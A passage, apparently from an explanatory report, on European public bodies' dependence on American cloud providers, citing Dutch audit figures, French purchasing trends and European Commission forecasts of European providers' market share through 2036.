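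Other public bodies have stayed with American companies or moved towards them. The Dutch tax office uses Microsoft's cloud, and the Flemish government recently formed a partnership with Microsoft. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined 1,588 cloud services used by the Dutch central government and found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied more than half of them. In France, SecNumCloud services' share of the central purchasing agency's cloud sales fell in 2025.

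The Commission expects that without new rules, European providers' share of the whole market, now 15%, will be between 10% and 17% in 2036. It evidently does not expect worry about American power alone to change the market.

The Commission published these figures nine days before the loss of Fable 5, so they don't reflect how buyers reacted to it. They also measure cloud services in general, so they might not change if a company replaced an American model with a French one, because it could still rent its machines from Amazon. The Commission estimates that 70% of public-sector uses still run on the authorities' own premises. Many of these bodies have no American cloud service to leave and will choose a supplier when they first buy AI.
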